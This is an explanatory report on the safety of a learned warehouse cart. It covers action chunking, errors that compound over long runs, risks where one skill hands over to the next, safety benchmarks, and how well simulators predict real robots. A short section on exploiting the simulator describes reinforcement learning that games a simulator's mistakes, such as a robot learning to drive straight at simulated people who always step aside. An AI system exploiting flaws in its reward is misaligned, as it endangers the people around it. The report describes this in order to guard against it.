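In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) agree that chunking helps but dispute the reason. They compared it with a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier, and with a variant that picks the delay at random at each step. The table gives success rates in simulation, with the best chunk length or delay for each test.

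| Test | Single actions, no delay | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On the Libero tests, a fixed delay did about as well as chunking or better, so executing actions in an unbroken sequence cannot fully explain chunking's benefit. Lazzati and colleagues offer three explanations. An older observation comes from earlier in the task, when the robot has had less time to drift from the demonstrated situations. People also pause, for example to make sure of their grip on a drawer handle, and a policy that sees only the current image cannot tell how long the pause has lasted. A chunked policy also learns to predict each action from many different delays,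 which works like averaging several models. A single fixed delay lacks this averaging, which would explain its poor result on Tool Hang.

A repeat of the comparison on a real robot arm covered three tasks, with 50 rollouts per method and task. Single actions did poorly, a fixed delay did better but generally fell short of chunking, and random delays matched or exceeded chunking. The arm took 15 actions per second. In other experiments at 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, so short unbroken sequences do matter at high rates.

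Zhang and colleagues assume that deviations fade, while Lazzati and colleagues assume only that the machine does not amplify them. Lazzati and colleagues obtain the same bound for chunks and delays of k steps, a factor of order (k + 1)^(H/k). With k = 10 and H = 280, this factor is about 10²⁹, compared with about 10⁸⁴ in the worst case without chunks or delays. Neither number is useful for predicting what a cart will do. If the machine receives target positions and reaches them almost exactly, Lazzati and colleagues obtain much milder growth, on the order of H²ε for single actions and H²ε/k for chunks or delays.

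Both methods make the machine act on old information. If the cart took 15 actions per second in chunks of ten, it would travel 1.3 metres at top speed before the policy used another image, and somebody could step out from behind a shelf in that time. Chunking may keep the cart on its route, but a separate component would have to detect people at the full rate of the sensors.

### From the maze to the cart

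ZALT's maze is discrete, which is the milder case. Every move ends on a grid cell, so ZALT can choose a wrong action but cannot drift. Completing a 281-step task in the maze is therefore no evidence that a cart with continuous steering would stay on course for a similar number of decisions.

The company could try to keep the cart in the discrete regime. The policy would choose from the same six actions, and a low-level controller would use markers on the floor to finish each move at a known point and heading. This would correct small errors at every marker instead of letting them accumulate. The controller, rather than the policy, would have to handle heavy loads, wet floors and anyone standing on the next marker.

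Known dynamics would rule out exponential growth in errors, but a simulator provides them only as far as it is accurate, and accuracy on the demonstrated routes is not enough. The two machines in the proof behave identically on those routes and differ only in how they respond to a sideways error. A simulator tuned on recordings of good driving could match the recordings perfectly and still represent the wrong machine. To check the simulator, the company needs recordings of the real cart off its route, for example after a deliberate nudge. Chunking is less demanding, because if the real machine is stable on its own, the chunked policy can be stable even when its implicit model of the machine is inaccurate.

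All these bounds describe worst cases. The two machines were designed to make the learner fail, and a real cart may behave far better. Foster and colleagues trained cloned policies on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions and on an Atari game, at several horizons each. Performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the horizon grew, and in the game it improved slightly. They also say that current theoretical assumptions are often too coarse to explain when cloning becomes unstable in practice.

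The objection is right that a long horizon alone does not make a policy fail, but this does not establish whether small errors will stay small on the company's cart. The walking robot did well with continuous actions, while the real arm did poorly with single actions even on short tasks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of such failures to pauses by human demonstrators, which are unrelated to instability. The worst-case results are still useful because they show that error growth depends mainly on how the machine responds to small errors and whether the demonstrations include any.

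### Measuring error growth on one machine

Zhang and colleagues define two quantities that a company could measure on its own cart. The *on-expert error* is the sum of squared differences between the policy's actions and the expert's in the situations the expert reaches. The *trajectory error* is the sum of squared differences in state and action between a run by the policy and a run by the expert from the same starting point, with a cap on each step's contribution. The ratio of trajectory error to on-expert error shows how much the machine amplifies the policy's mistakes.

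The company would measure this ratio in an empty aisle for runs of increasing length, such as 35, 70, 140 and 280 decisions. Between 35 and 70 decisions, the ratio would stay about the same if errors do not compound, double if it grows in proportion to the horizon, and increase by a factor of about 5.5 if it grows by 5% per decision. The company can therefore use short runs to detect compounding before anyone attempts a full errand. Once the errors reach the cap, the ratio can no longer grow exponentially, so a flat curve at long horizons is weak evidence against compounding if the cart is already far off its route.

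A human driver never repeats a route exactly, so the engineers should also compare pairs of expert runs to learn how much variation is normal. Some of the policy's runs should start with the cart a few centimetres to one side. If the offset shrinks, the policy and the cart are stable together, at least for errors of that size. If it grows, the company should collect demonstrations of recovery or change how the policy commands the cart before assigning longer errands. The engineers should repeat the measurements with different loads and floor surfaces, because either can change how the cart responds to the same correction.

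## Whether skills that work separately stay safe when joined

Splitting an errand into short segments limits how far an error can grow within any one of them. But with 33 segments per errand, one learned policy takes over from another about 32 times. In a newly composed errand, some of these handovers follow a sequence of segments that no recording contains.

### When one segment can follow another

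A segment has to end in a state from which the next one works, and it has to preserve whatever later segments rely on.

Konidaris and Barto (2009), in *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*, built a learning method on the requirement that each skill end where the next can start. A skill in their method has a policy, a condition for stopping, and an *initiation set*, which contains the states where the policy may start. The agent first learns a skill that reaches the goal, then learns from which states that skill succeeds. This set becomes the target of a new skill, and the process repeats until the chain extends back to the start. For every pair of neighbours in a finished chain,

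states where skill i can end ⊆ initiation set of skill i + 1

Konidaris and Barto credit the idea to earlier work in robotics, where engineers usually supplied the controllers and their initiation sets. Their method learns both by trial and error, so it needs no model of the machine, but it offers no formal guarantee. Bagaria and Konidaris (2020) combined this method with deep neural networks in *Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining*.

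In the experiments, a simulated ball had to roll past obstacles into a hole. A start counted as valid if the skill reached its target within 250 steps. The ball bounced off obstacles without losing energy, and the agent could use the bounces as shortcuts, so a start was valid even if the ball hit an obstacle on the way to the target. If the warehouse cart's initiation sets came from the same rule, they could include starts from which the cart brushes against someone and still arrives.

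The initiation sets would also cover what later segments rely on if the state description included everything that matters, but a cart's sensors rarely provide such a description. For example, a cart with a forward-facing camera can reach a crossing in the right position while carrying a load that the camera can't see and that the next segment's recordings never included.

### The arithmetic of 33 segments

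Suppose that each segment succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. ZALT completed 55% of its unseen tasks with plans of about 33 segments, so

p³³ = 0.55, which gives p ≈ 0.982

About one segment in 56 would fail. To complete 99% of errands, the cart would need p ≈ 0.9997, or one failure in about 3,300 segments, which is about 60 times fewer. The ZALT estimate is also rough because it comes from only 18 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for p would run from about 96.8% to 99.1%.

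Independent failures are a poor assumption here. The maze never changes, so if the policies choose their actions deterministically, a segment entered in the same way either always works or always fails. One bad segment at a busy junction would then make every task that passes through it fail. On a real cart, failures can also cluster because a wet floor affects the whole errand.

The way one segment ends also affects the next. Suppose every segment succeeds 99.9% of the time from its demonstrated starts. We would predict from separate tests of the segments that 97% of errands succeed. But if one join in ten leaves the cart slightly outside those starts, and the next segment then succeeds only 90% of the time, the average success rate per segment drops to 98.9% and only about 70% of errands succeed.

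The chance that at least one segment fails is at most the sum of the segments' individual failure chances, however the failures depend on each other. If an errand has 33 segments that each fail 0.03% of the time, at most 1% of errands will have a failed segment. This calculation requires each segment's failure rate within errands, which may be higher than its rate in separate tests.

### Routes made of demonstrated pieces

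The formula also holds only if the plan is right. Jacobson and Xue tested ZALT's planning by replacing the network that predicts the next hub with breadth-first search, which finds the route with the fewest hops between two hubs. The search could use only demonstrated segments, and the policies that execute them stayed the same. These routes completed none of the 36 tasks, although they should have done at least as well as ZALT's own if success depended only on the number of segments.

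Jacobson and Xue explain that the search proposed impossible routes, such as opening the blue lock with the red key. (The example is puzzling, because their appendix lists red as one of the two keys for the blue diamond's door.) Such routes can arise when the agent walks down a corridor to a door with the right key in one recording, and is in the same corridor with a different key in another. A map of connections includes the corridor and the door, but nothing in it rules out reaching the door with the wrong key.

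In another test, Jacobson and Xue removed the memory from the network that encodes observations, and success again fell to zero on all tasks. In one successful run of the full system, the agent saw the same view at steps 2, 42 and 92, and ZALT assigned it to three different hubs because the agent had done different things in between. Without memory, ZALT merges such moments into one hub and so joins situations that only look alike.

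A warehouse could produce a similar error. In one recording, the cart picks up a tall pallet, reaches a crossing and turns into a wide, level aisle. In another, it passes the same crossing empty and goes down a ramp. A planner can join the first half of one recording to the second half of the other and send a top-heavy cart down the ramp, even though a person drove every segment of that route safely in the recordings. Unlike the maze, where a wrong key ends the episode, the warehouse has nothing to stop the cart at the top of the ramp.

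ZALT's hub predictor is meant to avoid such routes by taking the history into account. In the maze, it could learn which histories end in failure from 120 recordings of deliberate mistakes. No company would deliberately tip over 120 loaded carts to collect equivalent data. The predictor also can't reject a history just because it is new, since every unseen task requires a new one. Its probabilities measure how well a hop fits the demonstrated patterns, not how dangerous the hop is.

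### Task success and safe success

*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests how well planners include a precaution at the right point in a plan. In ten of its 23 simulated robot-arm tasks, the goal is safe only if the robot first deals with a hazard, for instance by moving a power strip before watering a plant. The planners are large multimodal models, which take text and images as input and choose from ready-made skills such as grasping, placing and pouring. A run is a *safe success* if it reaches the goal and its final state also meets the task's safety condition.

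| Planner and tasks | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all hazardous tasks | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini, watering near a power strip, harder grasp | 64% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini, watering near a power strip, easier grasp | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, tasks with four steps | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, task with five steps | 48% | 0% |

With the easier grasp and no power strip, all five models in the study achieved 100% safe success, so they could handle the watering itself. With the power strip present, the easier grasp raised GPT-4o mini's task success to 100% but reduced its safe success to zero. A company that improved one segment and checked only deliveries could miss a similar drop in safety.

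The last two rows are only weak evidence that longer tasks are less safe. All the four- and five-step tasks contain a hazard, while most of the two-step tasks do not, and there is only one five-step task. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may plan better.

In another set of 100 runs, GPT-4o mini identified the electrical hazard every time. In 52 of them, its first plan included the right precaution, placing the power strip somewhere safe, but left out the step of picking it up. All 52 runs ended unsafely, including 32 in which the plant still got watered.

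Zhang, Dong and colleagues also trained imitation policies, each on 100 demonstrations of one whole task. Safe success was 20 to 59 percentage points lower on tasks that needed a precaution than on the same tasks without the hazard. Every demonstration showed the order of the steps, so the policies did not have to work it out. Part of the gap probably comes from the extra work, since moving a power strip or a bag of flour gives the robot more chances to fail. The researchers also had real arms move a disconnected power strip before watering, but only to illustrate the sequence, not to measure how often it succeeds.

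A safety label based on the final state can miss dangerous moments. If the robot poured the water first and moved the strip afterwards, the final state could still count as safe. Separate scores for safety and success can also mislead, because a robot that does nothing is usually safe. When the instructions stressed avoiding risk, the share of GPT-4o's runs on four tasks that succeeded safely fell from 59% to 21%, while the share that ended safely without completing the task rose from 7% to 52%. *MANIGUARD* (2026) therefore sorts every run into one of four classes by whether it succeeded and whether it was safe. It also reports how many runs count as safe only because the robot never touched anything relevant to the task.

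### Procedural safety

Kim and colleagues use *procedural safety* to mean keeping a task's order, preconditions and constraints intact throughout a run, and staying in states from which the machine can recover. They warn that a system may look competent at each step "while still accumulating hidden risk". They also consider capability benchmarks insufficient for assessing procedural safety.

Some recent benchmarks express such requirements precisely enough for a program to check. In one scene from *SafeStage*, a robot has to put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle rests on the can. If it simply moves the can, the bottle falls, but an ordinary success check still passes because the can reaches the plate. *SafeStage* has 27 tasks with hazards of this kind, which exist before the robot starts. The run is unsafe if

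t_commit < t_resolve

where t_commit is the moment when moving the target can first cause harm, and t_resolve is the moment when the robot has removed the hazard. The score depends on the order of two events, so a test of either movement alone cannot produce it.

*SafeManip* writes its rules in a logic for sequences of events. One rule requires a skill's local preconditions to hold whenever the skill starts, so the robot may not put a pan on an occupied burner. A recovery rule requires a robot that hits a drawer or door to draw back and return the drawer or door to a safe position. A hygiene rule requires a robot that has touched raw food to be sanitised before it touches a clean bowl. Each of these contacts is harmless by itself, and they can be many segments apart.

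Both benchmarks score runs using exact information from the simulator, such as the position of every object. A real cart would have to get this information from its own sensors before it could follow the rules or detect violations.

### Abrupt switching

Switching between skills can be dangerous even when their order is right. In *Learning from Guided Play*, Ablett, Chan and Kelly (2021) trained a simulated robot arm on several short tasks, using a scheduler that switched between them at fixed intervals. They warn that on a physical robot, the abrupt switching could make unexpected and harmful movements worse. They recommend limiting the robot's movements and suggest that a softer transition between policies could also help.

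Suppose the cart ends one segment at its top speed of 2 metres per second, and the next begins with a turn of 1 metre radius that the demonstrator always took at 0.5 metres per second. Sideways acceleration grows with the square of the speed, so it would be 16 times as high, at 4 metres per second squared instead of 0.25, which is enough to shift or topple some loads. Slowing to 0.5 metres per second at a gentle 1 metre per second squared takes about 1.9 metres, so the cart has to brake during the previous segment. But a policy like ZALT's receives only the next hub as its destination, so it has no information about the turn after that hub. This problem did not appear in the maze because the agent there carries no speed from one move to the next.

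Blending the commands of two policies would smooth the switch between them, but it can also create a hazard. If one policy steers left around a person and the other steers right, the average of their commands leads straight toward the person.

Ablett and colleagues also explain why demonstrations often omit the states that occur where one skill follows another. Engineers usually reset the scene before each recording, while a skill in use starts from whatever state the previous skill left, perhaps with an object still in the gripper. The researchers had the expert perform tasks in random order without resetting the scene each time. On three of four tasks, learning was generally faster and final performance did not change significantly. On the fourth, a tight insertion, final performance was clearly worse. Recording transitions therefore seems sensible, but it did not solve the problem in their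 tests.

### How much separate testing can cover

Composition still makes testing and monitoring easier. A segment of about eight decisions is short enough to repeat many times, with different loads and people in different places, and the results apply to every errand that uses it. When a segment fails, the engineers know where to look. The cart could also slow down at each join to confirm its position, speed and load before continuing, whereas a single policy for the whole errand has no such obvious checkpoints.

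ZALT runs each policy until the agent reaches the expected hub, so a cart that missed a junction would keep driving. The cart would need a time limit for each segment and a safe response when the limit expires. A match with the expected hub also shows only that the situation resembles one in the recordings.

The number of joins depends on the map. Jacobson and Xue don't report ZALT's number of hubs or segments, so suppose the warehouse has 100 hubs, each with three segments leading in and three leading out.

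| What has to be tested | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Single segments | 300 |
| Pairs of consecutive segments | 900 |
| Runs of three segments | 2,700 |
| Runs of 33 segments | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The company could test 900 pairs of segments. This would be enough if each segment depended only on how the one before it ended, but the pallet on the ramp may come from a shelf the cart visited ten segments earlier. The company could not test every possible history.

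The practical alternative is to test each segment under the conditions it might inherit, instead of after each possible history. The engineers would list these conditions, such as three kinds of load, three entry speeds, and a dry or wet floor. That makes 18 combinations, or 5,400 cases for 300 segments. At each join, the cart would check that the next segment had passed its tests under the current combination of conditions. Rules that enforce a safe order could work the same way.

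This method fails if the list leaves something out. The cart might set down a pallet in an aisle that it has to use in a later segment, or it might block a door that people need. These effects remain in the building rather than in the cart, so a test that starts with a clear aisle will miss them.

### Tests that would settle it

Jacobson and Xue could get much of the answer for ZALT in simulation by running each segment once from its demonstrated start and once from the state in which the previous segment left the agent. They could then classify the eight failures on unseen tasks as bad plans, bad segments or bad joins. If most were bad segments, more practice on those segments could help. If most were bad plans, ZALT would need a better planner, and if most were bad joins, it would need recordings of transitions.

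The company can examine plans before the cart moves. A warehouse with 200 shelf positions and ten packing stations has only 2,000 possible deliveries, so a program can generate every route and flag combinations of load, place and order that no demonstration contains. Engineers could then review the flagged routes.

The joins need driving tests in an empty aisle. Suppose each segment, tested separately, breaks a limit such as the maximum speed at junctions in 0.1% of runs. If joining the segments didn't change that rate, at most 3.3% of errands with 33 segments would contain a violation. Violations in ten of 100 complete errands would be strong evidence that the joins add risk. A rate close to the predicted 3.3% would support testing this limit segment by segment, at least for the loads, speeds and routes in those errands.

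## Whether simulated results predict what a real robot does

Running each of the cart's 5,400 segment tests once in a real aisle would take 180 hours, at two minutes per run including the reset. A simulator could finish them overnight. Whether the results would hold for the real cart depends partly on what the company wants to learn. Choosing the better of two policies requires the simulator to rank them correctly, but deciding whether the cart is safe enough to use requires it to give the right rate of harmful events.

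### Where simulators and robots differ

Aljalbout and colleagues list the simplifications that simulators usually make. The last column of the table applies them to the cart.

| Source of the gap | Usual simplification | Possible effect on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Rigid objects that touch at points, with a simple friction rule | The wheels slip on dust, or a soft load shifts |
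| Motors | The exact torque, at once | Play in the gears delays the start of a turn |
| Battery | Usually left out | The cart accelerates more weakly late in a shift |
| Delay | Images and commands arrive immediately | The policy acts on an old image |
| Sensors | Random noise of a fixed size | Depth readings drop out at the edge of a shelf, where a person may appear |
| Appearance | Clean layouts and generic materials | The policy does not recognise a shelf wrapped in plastic |
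| People | Preset motions with basic reactions | A worker steps backwards into the cart's path |

Engineers cannot copy all of this into a simulator, because manufacturers often build filters and limits into their motor controllers and restrict access to them. Safeguards can also widen the gap between simulation and the real robot. Real robots often have virtual walls, or slow to a stop when they lose their connection, and a policy trained in simulation without these safeguards may react badly to them.

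*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports that a mobile robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 real runs (61.1%), a lower rate than in simulation. The paper attributes the drop mainly to drift in the robot's position tracking, along with imprecise execution of commands. With so few runs, the margin of error is more than 20 percentage points, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

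Even counting contacts is difficult in simulation. To save time, simulators check for collisions between simplified shapes, and only at fixed intervals. If the interval is 20 milliseconds, the cart moves 4 centimetres between checks at top speed. *VLPSA* (2026), which presents a safety filter for robot arms, compared the simulator's collision log with the detailed shapes of the objects. The detailed shapes overlapped in 89% of the collisions logged for another method but in only 41% of those logged for VLPSA, so the raw log would have made VLPSA look worse by comparison than it was. The simulator also missed some contacts, in which an obstacle moved although the log showed nothing touching it.

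### How a policy can exploit errors

Reinforcement learning is especially prone to exploiting a simulator's mistakes because it searches for whatever raises the score. For example, if simulated people always step aside, a robot rewarded for reaching its goal quickly may learn to head straight at them.

The program that produces the demonstrations may search in this way, even though behaviour cloning does not. A planner searching for the shortest route will cut a corner if the simulator applies no penalty when the cart scrapes along the shelf, and the policy will copy that route.

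Engineers can also exploit simulator errors unintentionally when they choose among policies. Suppose that 20 versions of the cart's policy would each complete 80% of real errands, and that these errors shift each version's simulated score at random with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 20 scores would be about 89% on average. The company would pick that version, but it would still complete only 80% of real errands.

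Another such advantage is sliding along walls, which raised the success rates of the agents that Pham and colleagues tested. Without sliding, agents got stuck in 43% to 71% of episodes, up from 4% to 6%. A real robot that brushes a wall would neither slide freely nor always stop, so neither setting gives its success rate.

### Ways to narrow the gap

*System identification* adjusts the simulator's physical parameters to match measurements from the real machine. Engineers drive the cart with a known series of commands and record its motion. They then run the same commands in the simulator with trial values for mass, friction, motor strength and delay, and look for the values φ that minimise

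E(φ) = Σₜ ‖s_real(t) − s_sim(t; φ)‖²

where s(t) is the cart's position, heading and speed at time t. After training a policy in the corrected simulator, they can test it on the cart and use the new recordings to repeat the fit.

Wrong parameters can also give a good fit. Suppose the cart needs 1.2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. A delay of 0.1 seconds followed by braking at 2 metres per second squared gives this distance, but so does a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 4 metres per second squared. From 1 metre per second, the stopping distances are 0.35 and 0.475 metres. A simulator fitted only at top speed could therefore be wrong by 12.5 centimetres at the speed the cart uses near people.

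Tuning parameters cannot fix a model with the wrong structure, such as one that treats a soft load as rigid. For such cases, Aljalbout and colleagues describe *residual models*, in which a network learns the difference between the simulator's predictions and real recordings, then adds it to the predictions as a correction. There is little reason to trust the correction far from the recorded situations, which will not include the cart hitting people.

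In domain randomisation, engineers choose a range for each uncertain parameter, for example a delay between 50 and 200 milliseconds, and the simulator draws new values for every run. Training then favours a policy that does well on average across the draws. For imitation learning, the demonstrator also has to perform the task under varied conditions, or the recordings will not show how to cope with them. Appearance is easier to vary because a program can redraw one demonstration with different lighting and textures.

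The policy remains unprepared for any condition that nobody thought to vary in the simulation. Average success rates also give little weight to rare combinations of conditions. If a wet floor, worn brakes and a heavy load coincide in one simulated run in 10,000, a policy could fail every such run and its average success rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points.

*Real-to-sim reconstruction* builds the simulated scene from recordings of a real place. Software first recovers the shapes from images taken at different angles. It then estimates which parts move and how heavy or slippery they are, and generates realistic images from new viewpoints. Aljalbout and colleagues note that moving parts are particularly hard to infer if nothing moved them during the recording. A camera tour of the warehouse would show a fire door but not how it swings. The reconstruction would also soon go out of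 date as stock moved.

Wang, Ruan and colleagues (*R2S-Eval*, 2026) rebuilt seven tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot in simulation by scanning the objects and matching the robot's geometry, controls and camera positions. In the simulator, they replayed the actions from 3,525 real demonstrations, and 97.8% completed the task. However, when a replay failed, the program shifted the object's starting position slightly and tried again, up to a limit, so the figure does not show how often the simulator reproduced the real outcome on the first attempt.

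Engineers can also design the machine to be easier to simulate, for instance by using depth readings instead of colour images. Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe combines several of these methods but still includes a test in the real environment, followed by corrections to the simulator and retraining.

### Measures of agreement

Studies of how well simulation predicts reality usually run several policies in both and compare the scores. *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

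r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is policy i's simulated score, yᵢ is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and an r of 0 means there is no linear relationship. A simulator that overstates every policy's score by 20 points can still have r = 1, because the line does not have to be y = x.

*Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

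ρ = 1 − 6 · Σᵢ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

where N is the number of policies and dᵢ is the difference between policy i's simulated and real ranks.

*Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) also accounts for how much a ranking mistake matters. Each policy's violation is the largest difference in real score between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. MMRV is the average of these violations across all policies, and its best possible value is zero.

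Suppose three policies complete 80%, 78% and 50% of real errands. If the simulator ranks the top two in the wrong order, ρ is 0.5 and MMRV is 0.013. If it ranks the bottom two in the wrong order, ρ is still 0.5, but MMRV is 0.187, because those two policies' real completion rates differ by 28 points instead of 2.

### Three simulators and five policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulated benchmarks with a real robot arm. It tested five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks under four kinds of change: visual conditions such as lighting and blur, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, and objects new to the policy. The comparison used 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts. The table gives the Spearman correlation between simulated and real results for each kind of change, and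 then the averages of all three measures.

| Benchmark | Visual | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average ρ | Average r | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |

REALM also came closest to reproducing the real robot's pattern of weaknesses. New objects hurt the real robot's performance most, followed by changes in layout, wording and visual conditions, and REALM produced the same order. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt performance most, so a company that relied on it might focus on layout when new objects are the bigger problem.

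Small differences between the tasks do not seem to explain the results. When the researchers replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other objects, including a carrot and a hotdog, the success rates changed but the ranking of the policies did not. They conclude that the realism of the simulator matters more than an exact match between objects.

However, five policies are too few to establish much. A simulator that ordered them at random would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more in about 12% of comparisons. The policies are also related, since three belong to one model family and two to another. REALM's lead over VLA-Arena depends entirely on the visual test. Without it, VLA-Arena would average 0.77 and REALM 0.73.

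The real ranking is uncertain too. Each policy had five real rollouts per task for each kind of change, or 45 in total, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Some of the apparent simulator errors may therefore be errors in the real ranking. The researchers warn against treating their results as a definitive ranking of simulators or policies.

The researchers also gave the policies a short period of further training, called *fine-tuning*, on a few demonstrations recorded in REALM. REALM's average rank correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and its MMRV halved to 0.015. Some policies performed worse on some tasks afterwards, so better performance alone does not explain the improvement in these measures. The researchers think that unfamiliarity with the simulator lowers a policy's score for reasons unrelated to the real robot, and that fine-tuning removes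 this effect.

Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulated pattern of weaknesses matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulator. The researchers could identify the best number only by comparing against real results, so a company without such results would not know how many demonstrations to use. Its simulated score would also come from a fine-tuned copy of the policy, not the one on its cart.

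### Higher correlations

Jeon and colleagues report much closer agreement for RoboWorld, their learned video simulator. Across eight policies, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard of RoboArena, a large benchmark of real trials.

Several differences in design could explain why these figures are higher than REALM's. RoboWorld starts each rollout from the first camera images of a real RoboArena trial, so it begins with the real scene instead of a hand-built copy. Its 4,186 rollouts, about 520 per policy, cover a wide variety of scenes and tasks, and the correlation rose as the number of trials increased. RoboWorld also compares overall scores, whereas REALM makes a separate comparison for each kind of change, using only a few real trials for each.

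The scoring also differs. An AI model scores each generated video from zero to five for progress. If the video breaks down after the robot has touched the object, the policy still gets three or four points. When runs are scored only as success or failure, the Pearson correlation falls to 0.901 and the Spearman correlation to 0.922. Partial credit is reasonable for ranking policies, since a policy should not lose points because the simulator failed. But these breakdowns happen mostly during contact, when objects may dissolve or change shape, and contact is the part of a run that matters most for safety.

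The scores are also too high. On about 100 rollouts scored by both people and the AI judge, the judge's scores averaged roughly one point higher, and it sometimes marked a rollout as successful when nothing in the scene had changed. Scoring every rollout too high by the same amount would not change a correlation.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a nuclear facility and a disaster site, and obtained a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. This shows that the ranking stayed much the same when the background changed. They suggest that RoboWorld could safely evaluate policies before deployment in such places, but there were no real trials in a nuclear facility to compare the results with.

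Wang and colleagues tested six policies on their seven reconstructed tasks, with 20 real and 200 simulated trials per task. Real and simulated success rates differed by 2.13 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. When AI judges ranked the policies from videos of the simulated runs, their rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.957 with real success.

A high rank correlation was easy to achieve with these policies because three succeeded in 54% to 66% of real trials and the other three in 2% to 7%. A simulator that separated the strong group from the weak one, but ordered the policies within each group at random, would average a rank correlation of 0.77.

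For the three strong policies, the simulated and real success rates differ by a surprisingly small average of 2.5 points. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce an average difference of nearly 9 points in samples of this size, even with a perfect simulator. Repeating the comparison with more real trials would be worthwhile before anyone relies on the 2.13 figure.

Wang and colleagues also trained two versions of the policy, one on real data for the robot and one on simulated data for the simulator, and they do not claim that the two behave identically. Their method can help a company choose among types of policy, but it would not reveal a fault in the particular policy installed on the cart.

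### Correct rankings with wrong rates

Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real results would not establish whether a policy is safe. Suppose the company tests four policies for its cart, and simulated people notice the cart in time more often than real people do.

| Policy | Deliveries, simulated | Deliveries, real | Injuries per 10,000 errands, simulated | Injuries per 10,000 errands, real |
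|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 97% | 0.1 | 2 |
| B | 96% | 95% | 0.2 | 4 |
| C | 94% | 93% | 0.3 | 6 |
| D | 92% | 91% | 0.4 | 8 |

For deliveries and for injuries, both correlations are exactly 1 and MMRV is 0. The company would correctly choose policy A. At 1,000 errands a day, it would expect one injury every 100 days, but the real cart would injure someone every five days.

A limited real trial would probably not expose the error. Policy A would have an 82% chance of completing 1,000 real errands without an injury, and its delivery rate would be within one percentage point of the prediction.

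### Simulated and real safety violations

*MANIGUARD* is one of the few studies to compare safety violations as well as success. It tested three policies on a real robot arm and in similar simulated scenes. The two tasks were fetching an object from a cluttered table without knocking anything over and opening a drawer without toppling an object in the way. Each task had a standard and an altered version, giving 12 combinations of policy and setting, each with 30 simulated and 30 real rollouts. The intervals in the table are approximate and treat the 12 combinations as independent.

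| Measure | Pearson correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| Safe success | 0.88 | 0.62 to 0.97 |
| Violation rate | 0.09 | −0.51 to 0.63 |

The simulator was therefore informative about success but not about violations. In six comparisons, one policy had a strictly lower simulated violation rate than another, but the order was the same in the real results in only two. Differences in how often policies complete the task could alone produce most of the high correlation for safe success, because a policy that rarely completes the task also has few safe successes.

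The study's real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged the real violations while a program judged the simulated ones. With 30 rollouts, a violation rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and this noise would weaken any correlation. The simulated rates may also have varied too little to reveal a correlation, since no policy violated a rule on the clutter tasks in the main benchmark. Simulation may still predict violation rates, but this result gives the company no reason to assume that it does.

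The same kinds of failure occurred in simulation and on the real arm. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening the drawer in both. Simulation can thus help engineers discover hazards even if it cannot predict how often they will occur.

In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), 429 generated simulation tests reduced an early navigation program's success rate to 40.3%. Participants who test industrial navigation robots said the simulated failures resembled those of real robots, and one said that every real failure they had seen had already appeared in the simulated tests. The participants had little or no concern about the sim-to-real gap, but they still recommended testing on the real robot.

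*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) applied the same disturbances to a simulated and a physical navigation robot to measure how many failures simulation misses. Simulation revealed about 67% of the disturbances that made the physical robot fail. Another 28 looked harmless in simulation but made the physical robot leave its permitted area. This count of missed failures is stronger evidence than the participants' impressions, though the share would probably differ for another robot or simulator. Failures in simulation are worth investigating, but the real cart would have a substantial chance of failing even if simulation showed none.

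### Comparing near misses

To find out whether its simulator predicts harm, the company could compare near misses in simulation and in reality, since they are much more common than injuries. A foam dummy on a rail would move out from behind a shelf at different speeds and times as the cart approached. The simulator would run the same crossings with the same trained policy. Before the real runs, the engineers would write down how often they expected the cart to touch the dummy and to come within 1 metre, 50 centimetres and 20 centimetres of it.

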